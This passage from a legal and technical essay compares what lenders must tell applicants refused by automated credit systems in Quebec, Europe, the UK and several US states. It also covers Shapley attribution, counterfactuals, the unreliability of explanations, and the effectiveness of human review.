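Under the Access Act, public bodies generally cannot release industrial secrets that a supplier has given them unless the supplier consents. The 2026 report from the Commission d'accès à l'information found that many officials refuse requests for such secrets without contacting the supplier, and recommended that the law require them to contact the supplier. Under the usual interpretation, mandatory restrictions of this kind become optional when people ask for their own personal information. A recent judgment has put that in doubt, and the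 Commission wants the act clarified. It is also unclear whether any of these restrictions limit section 65.2. If they do, a student refused a bursary by software from a private supplier could receive a poorer explanation than a customer of the online lender.

### Article 86, Regulation B and California

Article 86 of the AI Act will require a "clear and meaningful" explanation, but only where other EU law does not already provide a right to one. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a European applicant can already get an explanation of a fully automated refusal under the GDPR, so Article 86 may add little for her. It will be more useful when a loan officer refuses an application after looking at a score.

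American credit law requires less explanation, but specifies more exactly what the lender must say. Under Regulation B, a lender must give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. It cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards. The official commentary adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help. The lender must disclose a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she will not see how it relates to credit. It does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of employment" is enough.

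In a 2022 circular, a form of guidance that does not bind courts, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to complex algorithms. It said that lenders may not use an algorithm for credit decisions if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form when the real reason was different. The bureau has since rejected much of its earlier guidance, withdrawing 67 documents in May 2025 alone, so the circulars may not represent its current policy. Either way, the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from Regulation B and its commentary.

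California's access right resembles the European one. From January 2027, a business that used automated decision-making technology for a significant decision must tell a person who asks why it used the technology, what logic it applied to her information, and what the outcome was. It will normally have 45 days to reply. The regulations let the business leave out trade secrets without first showing them to a regulator, which the GDPR, as the Court reads it, does not allow. No court has yet decided how detailed an explanation Colorado's new law requires.

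### The answer the applicant would receive

In Quebec, the lender could write:

> We used your income ($48,000 a year), your debts ($19,000), your time in your current job (four months) and your credit score (640). From these figures, our software estimated a 14 per cent chance that you would not repay the loan. We refuse applications above 10 per cent. Your short time in your job raised the estimate most, followed by your debts. You have the right to have this information corrected.

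A European lender would have to say more about its procedure, and would be wise to include a counterfactual:

> Our software compares each application with our records of past loans to estimate the risk of default. It used your income, debts, time in your current job and credit score, and estimated your risk at 14 per cent. We refuse applications above 10 per cent. Your short time in your job raised the estimate most, followed by your debts. If you had been in your job for 18 months and nothing else had changed, the estimate would have been 9 per cent and we would have approved the loan.

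A British lender could send the same letter because the United Kingdom kept the GDPR's phrase "the logic involved". However, British courts do not have to follow *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

In Vermont, Regulation B and FCRA would together produce something like this:

> We cannot approve your application. The principal reasons are your length of employment and the amount of your existing debts. We also used a credit score of 640, on a scale from 300 to 850, which your credit bureau calculated on 1 March 2027. The main factors that lowered your score were a late payment and high credit card balances. The bureau did not make this decision and cannot explain it. You can get a free copy of your credit report from the bureau within 60 days and dispute any errors in it.

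The full notice would also contain the bureau's contact details and a statement of the applicant's rights under ECOA. This letter explains the credit score in more detail than it does the lender's own model, even though the score had little to do with the refusal. The applicant might reasonably start by paying down her credit cards, although waiting a year in her job would help her more.

If the exemption for financial data did not apply, a Californian lender could write:

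> We used software to decide whether to lend you $10,000. It estimated your risk of default from your income, debts, time in your current job and credit score. Your short time in your job raised the estimate most. The estimate was 14 per cent, which is above our limit, so we declined your application. No employee took part in the decision.

This version leaves out the limit itself, on the assumption that the lender can show it is a trade secret.

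If a loan officer had made the final decision, a lender answering under Article 86 might write:

> Our software estimated a 14 per cent risk of default. A loan officer considered this estimate and your file and refused the loan, mainly because you had been in your job for only four months and already had $19,000 of debt.

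## How the main factors of a decision are calculated

The lender's letter to the Montréal applicant listed her four months in the job as the factor that raised the estimate most, followed by her debts. The lender has to work out that order itself, because the model's output is a single number, 14 per cent. It can read the factors off a table if the model is simple, but a complex model requires further calculations, and the lender's choices in those calculations can change which factor comes first.

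### Reading the factors off a scorecard

A scorecard gives an applicant points for each piece of information and adds them up. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes scorecards as linear models, which means that each answer earns its points regardless of the others. Suppose the Montréal lender replaced its model with a scorecard and approved anyone with at least 200 points. The applicant would get 145:

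| | Her figure | Her points | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $48,000 | 45 | 50 | 48 |
| Debts | $19,000 | 30 | 45 | 42 |
| Time in job | 4 months | 10 | 40 | 36 |
| Credit score | 640 | 60 | 65 | 90 |
| Total | | 145 | 200 | 216 |

Compared with people who barely passed, she is 30 points short on time in her job, 15 on debts and 5 on each of the other two factors. These add up to the 55 points she is missing, so the lender can name her time in the job first and her debts second.

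Even here, the lender has to choose a comparison. Compared with all applicants, many of whom have excellent credit, her largest shortfall is 30 points for her credit score, followed by 26 for time in her job. American rules allow lenders to compare her with all applicants or only with those at or slightly above the passing score. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) note in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that Regulation B and its official commentary describe both comparisons. Quebec's Section 12.1 doesn't mention a comparison.

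A conventional scorecard gives someone using 85 per cent of her available credit the same points for that whether she has a clean fifteen-year record or a two-year record with recent late payments. Some lenders therefore use other models, such as gradient-boosted trees, which combine the outputs of many small decision trees and can count her credit use differently in the two cases. These models don't give each answer a fixed number of points, so the lender needs another way to find the main factors.

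### Shapley attribution

Attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. One widely used method relies on Shapley values, which were originally a way to divide revenue among the players in a cooperative game (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, 2025). *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposed a version for credit refusals that compares the applicant with a reference applicant.

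Take a simpler lender, whose model uses only income and missed payments. It estimates a default risk of 0.60 for one applicant and 0.20 for a reference applicant with a higher income and no missed payments. To divide the difference between the two factors, the lender also runs the model on two imaginary people who each combine one of her figures with one of the reference applicant's:

| Income | Missed payments | Estimated risk |
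|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reference | 0.20 |
| Hers | Reference | 0.30 |
| Reference | Hers | 0.35 |
| Hers | Hers | 0.60 |

On its own, her income adds 0.10 to the risk, and her missed payments add 0.15. Together they add 0.40, which is more than the sum of the two. Perhaps the model has learned that missed payments are a worse sign in people with little money. The effect of her income therefore depends on when the lender puts it in. It adds 0.10 if it goes in first, but 0.25 if her missed payments are already there. The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders:

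- Income: (0.10 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.175
- Missed payments: (0.15 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.225

The two attributions add up to 0.40, the whole difference between her and the reference applicant, and her missed payments come first. The general formula for the attribution φᵢ of factor i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every set S of factors that leaves out i. |S| is the number of factors in S, and v(S) is the model's estimate when those factors have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i, which is always one half when there are two factors. The second bracket is what factor i adds to the estimate.

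The number of combinations doubles with each extra input. The Montréal lender's four inputs need only 16 runs of the model, but 20 inputs would need more than a million, so software often estimates the values instead. SHAP is the best-known program that does this. Some combinations also describe people who could not exist. For example, a person's credit use is her balance divided by her credit limit, so the lender cannot sensibly swap one of the three without the others. Sudjianto and Burakov swap all three together, but the result doesn't show which of the three to name in a letter.

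### How the comparison changes the answer

Suppose the simpler lender compares the same applicant with a different group. These people earn much more than the first reference applicant, but they have missed a few payments themselves. The model estimates a risk of 0.10 for them, 0.35 with only her income, 0.20 with only her missed payments, and still 0.60 with both. The attributions become:

- Income: (0.25 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.325
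- Missed payments: (0.10 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.175

Income now comes first, although the applicant, the model and the refusal are the same. Both calculations are correct, but one compares her with the first reference applicant and the other with the second group.

The leading factor can often change with the group an applicant is compared to. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records for five sets of 300,000 people and calculated the leading factor for 400 declined applicants in each set. They compared each applicant first with 50 random people who had narrowly passed, and then with the 50 narrow passers whom the model treated most like her. Switching groups changed the leading factor for 32 per cent of applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula, which is known in a simulation, changed it for only about 7 per cent.

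In one case, chosen because the change was unusually large, the applicant had a recent serious late payment and used 53 per cent of her available credit. The random group also used 53 per cent on average, so her late payments accounted for the whole gap. Everyone in the more similar group had paid late at some point, but they used only 27 per cent of their credit, so her credit use became the leading factor.

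Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a lender should compare a refused applicant with someone near the approval line. The notice has to explain why the lender refused her rather than approving her, and should show her where she fell short. A comparison with an outstanding applicant would do this less well. The 2022 proposal permits a reference near the line, but its example uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile for each input.

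The same argument applies in Quebec, where the factors must be those that "led to the decision". It rules out some options but leaves more than one, because both groups in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation had only just passed.

Shapley values can also give a low rank to a factor that the applicant would most want to check. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use add 4 units of risk, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 units equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and credit applications. If the credit bureau had wrongly recorded high credit use, correcting that error alone would lower the risk by 4 units, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check for it.

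A lender could instead rank each factor by how much the predicted risk falls when only that factor is corrected, but this can fail too. If a model adds a single penalty for low income, missed payments, or both, and an applicant has both, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor would seem to matter.

This makes it hard to test whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it names what actually produced the output. One common test is to remove the named factors and see whether the output changes. Another is to keep only the named factors and see whether the output stays the same. In the penalty example, income fails the first test and passes the second. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

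### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual, such as the 18 months in the European lender's letter, depends on the lender's limit as well as its model. Suppose the simpler lender refuses anyone with a risk above 0.40. The applicant's risk would have been 0.35 with the first reference applicant's income, or 0.30 with that person's payment record. Either change alone would have reversed the refusal, so the lender has two true counterfactuals but no ranking of the two factors.

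If the limit were 0.32, only the change to her payment record would reverse the refusal on its own. If it were 0.25, she would need both changes. The attributions would stay at 0.175 and 0.225 whatever the limit, because they explain only the estimate.

A counterfactual may be hard to act on. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) recounts the argument that a counterfactual shows people where they need to get to but not how to get there. The Montréal applicant might take a better-paid job to raise her income, for instance, but that would reset her time in the job to zero. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) adds that a complex model may not behave consistently around a counterfactual. It might approve her after 18 months in the job but refuse her after 20, or refuse a similar applicant who made the same change.

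The methods correspond to different terms in section 12.1. Attributions and lost scorecard points identify the "principal factors". A counterfactual is closer to "the reasons", because it connects a factor to the refusal, but it can leave out other principal factors. The "parameters", such as the limit, need no calculation. A sensible approach would be to use an attribution to choose the factors, and counterfactuals to check for any single factor that could have reversed the refusal if changed. None of these methods relies on a language model's own account of its reasons, which is a separate problem.

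### How often methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) gave the problem of conflicting explanations its name. Of the data scientists interviewed for the study, 84 per cent said they had come across such conflicts in their daily work. The study also compared six explanation methods on four benchmarks. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the median rank correlation between methods was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

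In more recent work on credit, explanation methods agree more on which factors matter than on their order. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour on cases similar to one person's. Across a credit risk dataset, the two methods shared eight of their top ten factors. The rank correlation for those eight was only 0.43, though eight factors are too few for a precise estimate, and the factor LIME ranked first was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. On a well-known set of German credit records, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that LIME shared six top factors with several versions of SHAP.

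*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that much of this disagreement is to be expected, because the methods calculate different quantities. Two methods conflict only if they use the same output, the same reference and the same way of removing factors. This explanation is useful to a researcher, but less so to an applicant whose letter doesn't mention the method.

The main factors identified for a decision can depend on the model as well as the explanation method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) applied SHAP to different models, making 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. Even when two models made the same prediction, the correlation between their factor rankings was below 0.5 in 35.4 per cent of comparisons. The rankings were mostly similar for models of the same type but often differed between tree-based and linear models.

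The explanations could differ and still be correct. Two lenders could refuse the same person, one mainly for her debts and the other for her short time in the job, and both could be describing their own models correctly. So a lender shouldn't build its explanations from a simpler substitute model just because the substitute makes the same decisions.

### Hiding a factor

A lender with several plausible explanations can pick one that leaves out an embarrassing factor. Hwang and colleagues showed how easily this could happen with SHAP. They trained a model on census records of 46,144 people in Virginia to predict who earned more than $50,000. For one person, SHAP ranked age as the most important factor when given exact ages but fifth when given age ranges, although the model had not changed. In separate tests, they retrained the model on grouped ages, and age moved by as many as 20 places for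 some people.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found a smaller effect. The largest typical change it highlights came from dividing age into three equal ranges, which moved about 5 per cent of the total attribution. This reordered factors in the middle of the ranking but never changed the top. The two results are compatible, because the later study reports medians for groupings chosen in advance, while Hwang and colleagues also looked at extreme cases. The median offers some reassurance to an honest lender, but it doesn't rule out a dishonest lender trying different groupings until one produces the explanation it wants.

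The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes earlier research in which researchers built models that discriminated against real people, while SHAP and LIME produced explanations that made the models look fair. This works because both methods test a model on artificial combinations of data, which a model can learn to recognise and treat differently.

Counterfactuals have a similar weakness. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender who tells a rejected woman that she needed €10,000 more income and two more years of work. The explanation is true, but the lender would also have approved her if she had been a man.

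They then asked whether an auditor could detect this. Using census data, they generated counterfactuals with and without a ban on changing sensitive factors, repeating this from different random starting points. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the version with the ban needed fewer changes on average, even though having fewer options should have meant more changes, so an auditor could not reliably recognise the ban from the average number of changes. In another example, the auditor had the lender's full code and found nothing wrong in the first ten explanations, but eight of the first 100 were worse than the lender's stated method should have produced.

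Hinns and colleagues conclude that regulators should rely less on detection and more on standard, reproducible procedures. In Quebec, a lender could voluntarily adopt such a procedure by recording its method, reference group and random settings before it refuses anyone. An investigator could then rerun the calculation, but this would not reveal any alternatives the lender had tried and discarded before recording the procedure.

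### What recipients understand

The most relevant experiment comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates lenders in the United Kingdom. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested how well consumers could judge credit card decisions. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) gives a planned sample of 8,860 people in four groups, each of which saw a different kind of explanation:

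- the applicant's data beside the average for past applicants;
- the factors the algorithm had considered, with their importance and direction;
- both of these;
- both, plus the rule behind the decision.

Each participant judged five applications. The decision was correct in two of them. In the other three, the algorithm had used wrong data, relied too much on one factor or ignored a relevant one. The algorithm assisted staff rather than deciding alone, so the study tests whether people understand explanations, not how they react to fully automated refusals.

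The summary page for the FCA's *Credit where credit is due* reports that the kind of explanation significantly affected people's judgement, but the effect depended on the type of error. According to *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary by the finance industry body AFIA, listing the data the algorithm used made wrong inputs harder to spot but helped people challenge flawed logic. Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes research note on role of AI in credit decisions* (2025) reports that consumers also welcomed extra information and felt more confident about disagreeing.

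The result about wrong inputs is a problem for Quebec's law, which requires a list of the information used, because people must spot errors in that list before they can ask for a correction. Greater confidence doesn't help an applicant who then disputes a correct figure instead of the mistaken one.

People may also read more into a list of factors than it contains. For example, "Your debts counted against you" does not show whether paying off $2,000 would help, or whether the model treats someone with no debts as a risk. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a project that aims to correct such misreadings, showed survey participants charts of what had affected the scores of people seeking higher credit limits, and asked whether each chart gave them enough information to answer questions about the result.

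The evidence on counterfactuals is mixed. Participants in a loan study, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), reported understanding counterfactual explanations less well than lists of factors (p = 0.015). *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) randomly assigned people to see no explanation, importance scores, a counterfactual with an exact value, or one with a range. Only the ranges significantly improved both understanding and trust compared with no explanation. A lender might therefore do better to write "between 18 and 30 months in your job" than "18 months", provided it has checked that its model would approve the applicant throughout that range.

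### Models that need no separate explanation

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that organisations should avoid many of these problems by using interpretable models for important decisions. A lender that uses a scorecard, for example, bases both its decision and its explanation on the same points. If it blames a factor for which the applicant received full points, it contradicts its own table, and an investigator needs only that table to detect the error.

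The usual argument for complex models is that they predict better. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reports that in a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods, models combining many smaller ones gained 3 to 5 points of AUC on credit data. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaults than to a randomly chosen borrower who repays. Accuracy matters to applicants too, because a less accurate model refuses more people who would have repaid.

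*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares a complex model, which had an AUC of 0.917, with an interpretable one, which had an AUC of 0.900. This means the complex model would correctly rank about 17 more of every 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case. A predictor rebuilt from the complex model's SHAP explanations reached 0.895, nearly matching the interpretable model. On this evidence, a lender can keep the extra accuracy and lose little by explaining the model afterwards. But these figures are averages over many people, and a method that explains well on average can still name the wrong factor in one applicant's letter.

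*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) points out that interpretable models become harder to follow as they grow, and a scorecard with 200 rows would not help many applicants. Some lenders might prefer a compromise, such as the method in *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), which uses explanations of a complex model to find the most useful inputs and then builds a small interpretable model from them. A lender could also keep a scorecard and add a complex component that corrects it, but would then have to explain the correction.

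Section 12.1 does not require any particular kind of model. The Montréal lender uses only four inputs, so a scorecard would be the obvious place to start. The lender would need a clear gain in accuracy to justify a model that is harder to explain.

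## Human review and the right to contest a decision

Suppose the Montréal applicant gets the credit bureau to remove the missed payment recorded on a card she has never held, and her score rises from 640 to 700. The score had little to do with the refusal, so when the lender enters the new one, the model's estimate falls only from 14 to 13 per cent. She has also paid off $8,000 of her debts, which brings the estimate down to 11 per cent, still above the limit of 10. She left her last job for a better-paid one, but the model has no field for that. To get the loan, she needs someone at the lender who will read her file and can make an exception to the limit.

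### What Quebec's law leaves open

Section 12.1 lets the person affected by an automated decision submit observations to an employee who can review it. For public bodies, a late amendment to *Bill 64* added this right to section 65.2.

Neither section expressly requires the employee to review anything, but the lender's credit review officer should at least consider the applicant's observations and decide whether they change the result. The narrowest reading, under which the officer only has to take the applicant's call, can hardly be right. There would be no point in requiring someone with the power to change the decision if that person could ignore the observations. However, no wording entitles the applicant to a full reassessment.

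The lender also doesn't have to give reasons for the outcome, or even tell her what it was, but it would owe her written reasons within 30 days if it refused to correct the record of the missed payment. The rules leave another gap if the officer upholds the refusal on a new ground, such as a period of unemployment. Because a person has now made the decision, it no longer seems to be "exclusively" automated, and the lender could argue that it doesn't have to explain the new ground.

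No deadline applies to the review, and the Gouvernement du Québec's guide sets none for public bodies either. A lender that took eight months to respond would not clearly have broken section 12.1, though by then the applicant would probably have borrowed elsewhere.

The section requires a member of the business's personnel to receive the observations, so a chatbot cannot do it. However, that employee may apparently use an AI tool for the review, including the lender's model. Running the model again makes sense when one of the figures was wrong. In this case it would produce 11 per cent and a second refusal, without anyone having considered why she changed jobs.

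### Contesting a decision in Europe and the United Kingdom

A European applicant would also start with the credit bureau. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, the bureau must tell the lender about the correction unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Article 40 of the Civil Code of Québec similarly requires notice to anyone who received the information in the previous six months. Neither provision requires the lender to reconsider its decision.

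Article 22 of the GDPR gives the European applicant the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Quebec's law most obviously lacks the right to contest, because someone who contests a decision expects a ruling on it. Under the European authorities' 2018 guidelines, the reviewer should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds. The lender normally has a month to respond and can take two more months for complex requests. If it does not act, it must give its reasons and tell the applicant that she can complain to the regulator.

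The Consumer Credit Directive is more specific. If a lender assesses a consumer's creditworthiness automatically, the consumer can ask for a review of both the assessment and the loan decision. An officer who checked only that the software had worked properly would review the assessment but not the decision.

The United Kingdom's Article 22C keeps much the same three rights, but it sets no standard for the review and no deadline of its own. The British reform uses the word "meaningful" for human involvement before a decision, but not for human intervention after one.

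### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a business in California can choose whether to let applicants opt out before an automated decision or appeal to a human afterwards. Sometimes it need not offer either, for example when it uses the technology only to assess whether job applicants could do the work, and the technology does so without unlawful discrimination.

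Many lenders would probably prefer appeals because they are cheaper. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, refuses 300, and finds that 5 per cent of those eligible use whichever right it offers. Its staff would decide 50 applications from scratch under an opt-out, but only 15 under an appeal. The opt-out is more valuable to an applicant with an unusual history, since the loan officer would form her opinion without first seeing the software's refusal.

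To rely on the appeal exception, the business must appoint a reviewer who meets much the same test that California sets for human involvement before a decision, and must let the applicant send that reviewer evidence. The business normally has 45 days to respond. Californians also have a general right to correct their personal information, but Zweifel-Keegan notes that the regulations on automated decisions do not mention it.

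### Colorado's right to meaningful review

Colorado's repealed 2024 act gave people a right to appeal, with human review if technically feasible. Its replacement changed this to a right to human review and describes the review in more detail, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) has the most demanding definition of review among these laws. The reviewer must have training and the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. She must consider the available relevant primary evidence and have enough information to understand the output's limitations and the main factors behind it. The bill also requires a reviewer who "does not default to the system output", which rules out an officer who simply runs the model again.

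However, the business must provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. If an officer earns $30 an hour and spends 20 minutes on a file, the review costs $10. A lender could hardly call that unreasonable for a $10,000 loan, but a shop that offers $100 instalment plans might. EPIC says human review under the act is available only "in some cases".

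The correction right does not require businesses to correct opinions, predictions or scores, so the applicant in Denver could have the missed payment removed but could not demand a change to the 14 per cent estimate.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would let creditors explain these rights in the notice of reasons that federal law already requires, as long as the notice also covered correction and human review. Under the draft, a business that refused someone because information was missing would have to name that information, but would not have to accept it until the person asked for a review. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, thought the draft strengthened reviewers' independence.

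Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected to the timetable in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. He asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, or for staged deadlines, and listed human review among the obligations with the greatest impact. He also complained that the state had not estimated the cost. The attorney general adopted the final rules on 19 November, six weeks before the act takes effect, according to Staney (2026) in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*.

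Elsewhere in the United States, the applicant could rely only on the federal credit statutes. Under the FCRA, the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate the missed payment. If it deletes the entry, it must notify the lender at her request, but the lender does not have to reconsider its decision.

The table assumes that California's exemption for financial data does not apply.

| Law | Correcting the missed payment | Challenging the refusal | Deadline for the review |
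|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec, section 12.1 | 30 days | Observations to an employee who can review the decision | None |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Normally one month | Human intervention, a chance to express her view, and a right to contest | Normally one month |
| UK, Article 22C | Normally one month | Representations, human intervention and a right to contest | None in the article |
| California ADMT rules | Normally 45 days | Opt-out beforehand or human appeal afterwards | Normally 45 days for an appeal |
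| Colorado SB 26-189 | Normally 45 days | Meaningful human review, if commercially reasonable | None in the act |
| ECOA and FCRA | Normally 30 days | No right to a review | Not applicable |

### Whether people notice a computer's mistakes

A right to human review is of little use if reviewers nearly always agree with the computer. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, describes an experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some of them had a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. When the aid missed an event, those students responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had no aid.

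Ben Green and Yiling Chen reported an experiment closer to the loan case in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). They asked people recruited online to predict loan defaults and the behaviour of defendants awaiting trial, with help from a model. The model often improved their predictions, but participants could not tell when it was right and did not rely on it more when it performed better. Professional loan officers might do better than these participants, but they also see far more cases and have more opportunity to learn that agreeing with the model is usually safe.

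Evidence from real decisions is a little more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had shown staff the wrong risk scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had other information from the call and the county's records. The students in the cockpit experiment had less reason to look for other information.

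### A French pupil with a score of zero

In 2021 a French girl applied to several lycées (upper secondary schools) and all of them refused her. Her marks were good, so her parents were surprised and asked to see the information behind the decision. Her file gave her 0.000 points for all her school results. The education authority then corrected what *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024) calls a gross administrative error. The report is by the Défenseur des droits (Defender of Rights), an independent public body that investigates complaints about public services.

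Officially, the Affelnet algorithm only helped officials allocate places, and a commission advised on the decisions. The authority argued that a zero could mean that a pupil had been absent or exempt from assessment. But a zero is so unusual that anyone who read the file should have checked it. When the Défenseur des droits asked what the commission had done, the authority produced no evidence that the commission had done anything. The Défenseur concluded that the decision was fully automated, and suspected that many others were too.

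The Défenseur des droits mentions only this complaint about Affelnet on this point, which may reflect how people complain more than how often such errors occur. It observes that people usually dispute the result of a decision rather than the process, because they cannot see the process. The girl's parents found the mistake only because they asked for the data.

The report also looks at university admissions, where French law requires a panel to assess each application on its merits. In 2018, the law degree at the University of Paris I received 14,777 applications, and panels had about a month to assess them. Ten people working on nothing else for 20 seven-hour days would have had less than six minutes per application. The Défenseur des droits does not blame the panels, whose task it considers partly impossible.

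Even with enough time, a reviewer may find it hard to disagree with the software. The report describes a tendency to trust machines, anchoring, in which the computer's answer shapes a person's first impression, and a bias caused by fear of blame. An employee who wrongly overrules the software has to defend her own judgement, but if she wrongly follows it, she can say that she relied on the software. If the lender's officers must write a justification for each approval above 10 per cent but not for each refusal, they will probably refuse more people.

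These examples concern people who take part before the decision is made. French law also requires a human to handle administrative appeals, and the Défenseur des droits had no particular criticism of that stage, partly because appeals are not processed in bulk. This supports Quebec's approach, since only people who ask will need a review, but many people who should ask for one will not.

### Reversal rates and the conditions for a real review

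Medicare Advantage plans are a privately run alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. Between 2014 and 2016, the insurers that run them overturned 75 per cent of the refusals that were appealed, according to a 2018 report by the health department's inspector general. Patients and their doctors appealed only about 1 per cent of refusals. Those who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who did not, and many of the original decisions did not involve an algorithm. Still, the insurers' employees were clearly able to reverse their own companies' decisions. Federal rules required a reviewer who had not taken part in the first decision, and who was a doctor if the dispute was about medical necessity.

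An audit in Michigan gives some idea of what happens without such conditions. Between 2013 and 2015, the state's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud. The agency later re-examined 62,784 of these findings. It found that 85 per cent of the 40,195 fully automated ones were wrong, as were 44 per cent of the 22,589 in which an employee had played some part. Employees may have prevented some errors, or they may have handled easier cases, but almost 10,000 people were still wrongly accused in the cases they worked on.

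Critics conclude that human review is often a formality that makes a bad system look acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He proposed that agencies show, before using a system, that it is suitable and that human oversight of it works. His argument is strong against relying on review to make a poor model safe, but weaker against offering review at all, since the French girl and the successful Medicare patients would have been worse off without it.

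Review seems to work best when the reviewer has authority, time, access to the full file and some independence from the first decision. An officer who has 72 seconds per file and sees only the estimate can make little use of her authority. Independence is harder to define when software made the first decision, but at a minimum the reviewer should not have set the cut-off, and her pay should not depend on how many refusals she upholds.

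The order in which the lender's officer sees the information may matter too. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that people followed fewer wrong recommendations when the software made them think first, for instance by having them decide before they saw its answer. So the officer could read the applicant's corrected credit report, list of debts and explanation of the job change, and write down a provisional view before opening the model's estimate. The officer could then approve the loan at 11 per cent, or refuse it and explain why.

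The lender could also check whether its reviews work. The Défenseur des droits recommends defining the reviewer's task and resources in advance, and supports proposals to test reviews regularly for effectiveness. It cautions that measuring how often reviewers approve the software's decisions is not enough, although a reviewer who always agrees is suspect. A more direct test would be to add a few files with known mistakes to the officer's queue, such as a missed payment on someone else's card that is wrongly attributed to the applicant, and count how many the officer finds.

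## Decisions made by generative models

Suppose the Montréal lender replaces its credit model with a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The lender's software sends the model the applicant's whole file, which consists of her application form, credit report and three months of bank statements, and instructs it to answer "approve" or "refuse", with reasons. The model outputs "refuse", followed by a short paragraph about her four months in the job and her debts. The software emails her the result.

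Section 12.1 makes no exception for generative models. The lender can give notice as easily as before, but it will find it much harder to explain the decision.

### When the output is a decision

The automatic refusal is plainly a decision. Other uses of the same model are less clear.

Suppose the applicant first asks the chatbot on the lender's website whether she would qualify. She enters her figures, the chatbot tells her she would not, and she never applies. Section 12.1 probably covers this, although the lender could argue that it only gave her information. Under the Quebec government's guide, reaching a conclusion about a specific situation counts as a decision, and the chatbot used her personal information to reach one that may have kept her from getting a loan. Section 12.1 would not apply if the chatbot had told her only that the lender prefers a year in the same job, since that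 is not about her.

A business would struggle to avoid responsibility for its chatbot's answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That case was about misleading information, but a lender that blamed its chatbot for refusing someone a loan would face much the same objection.

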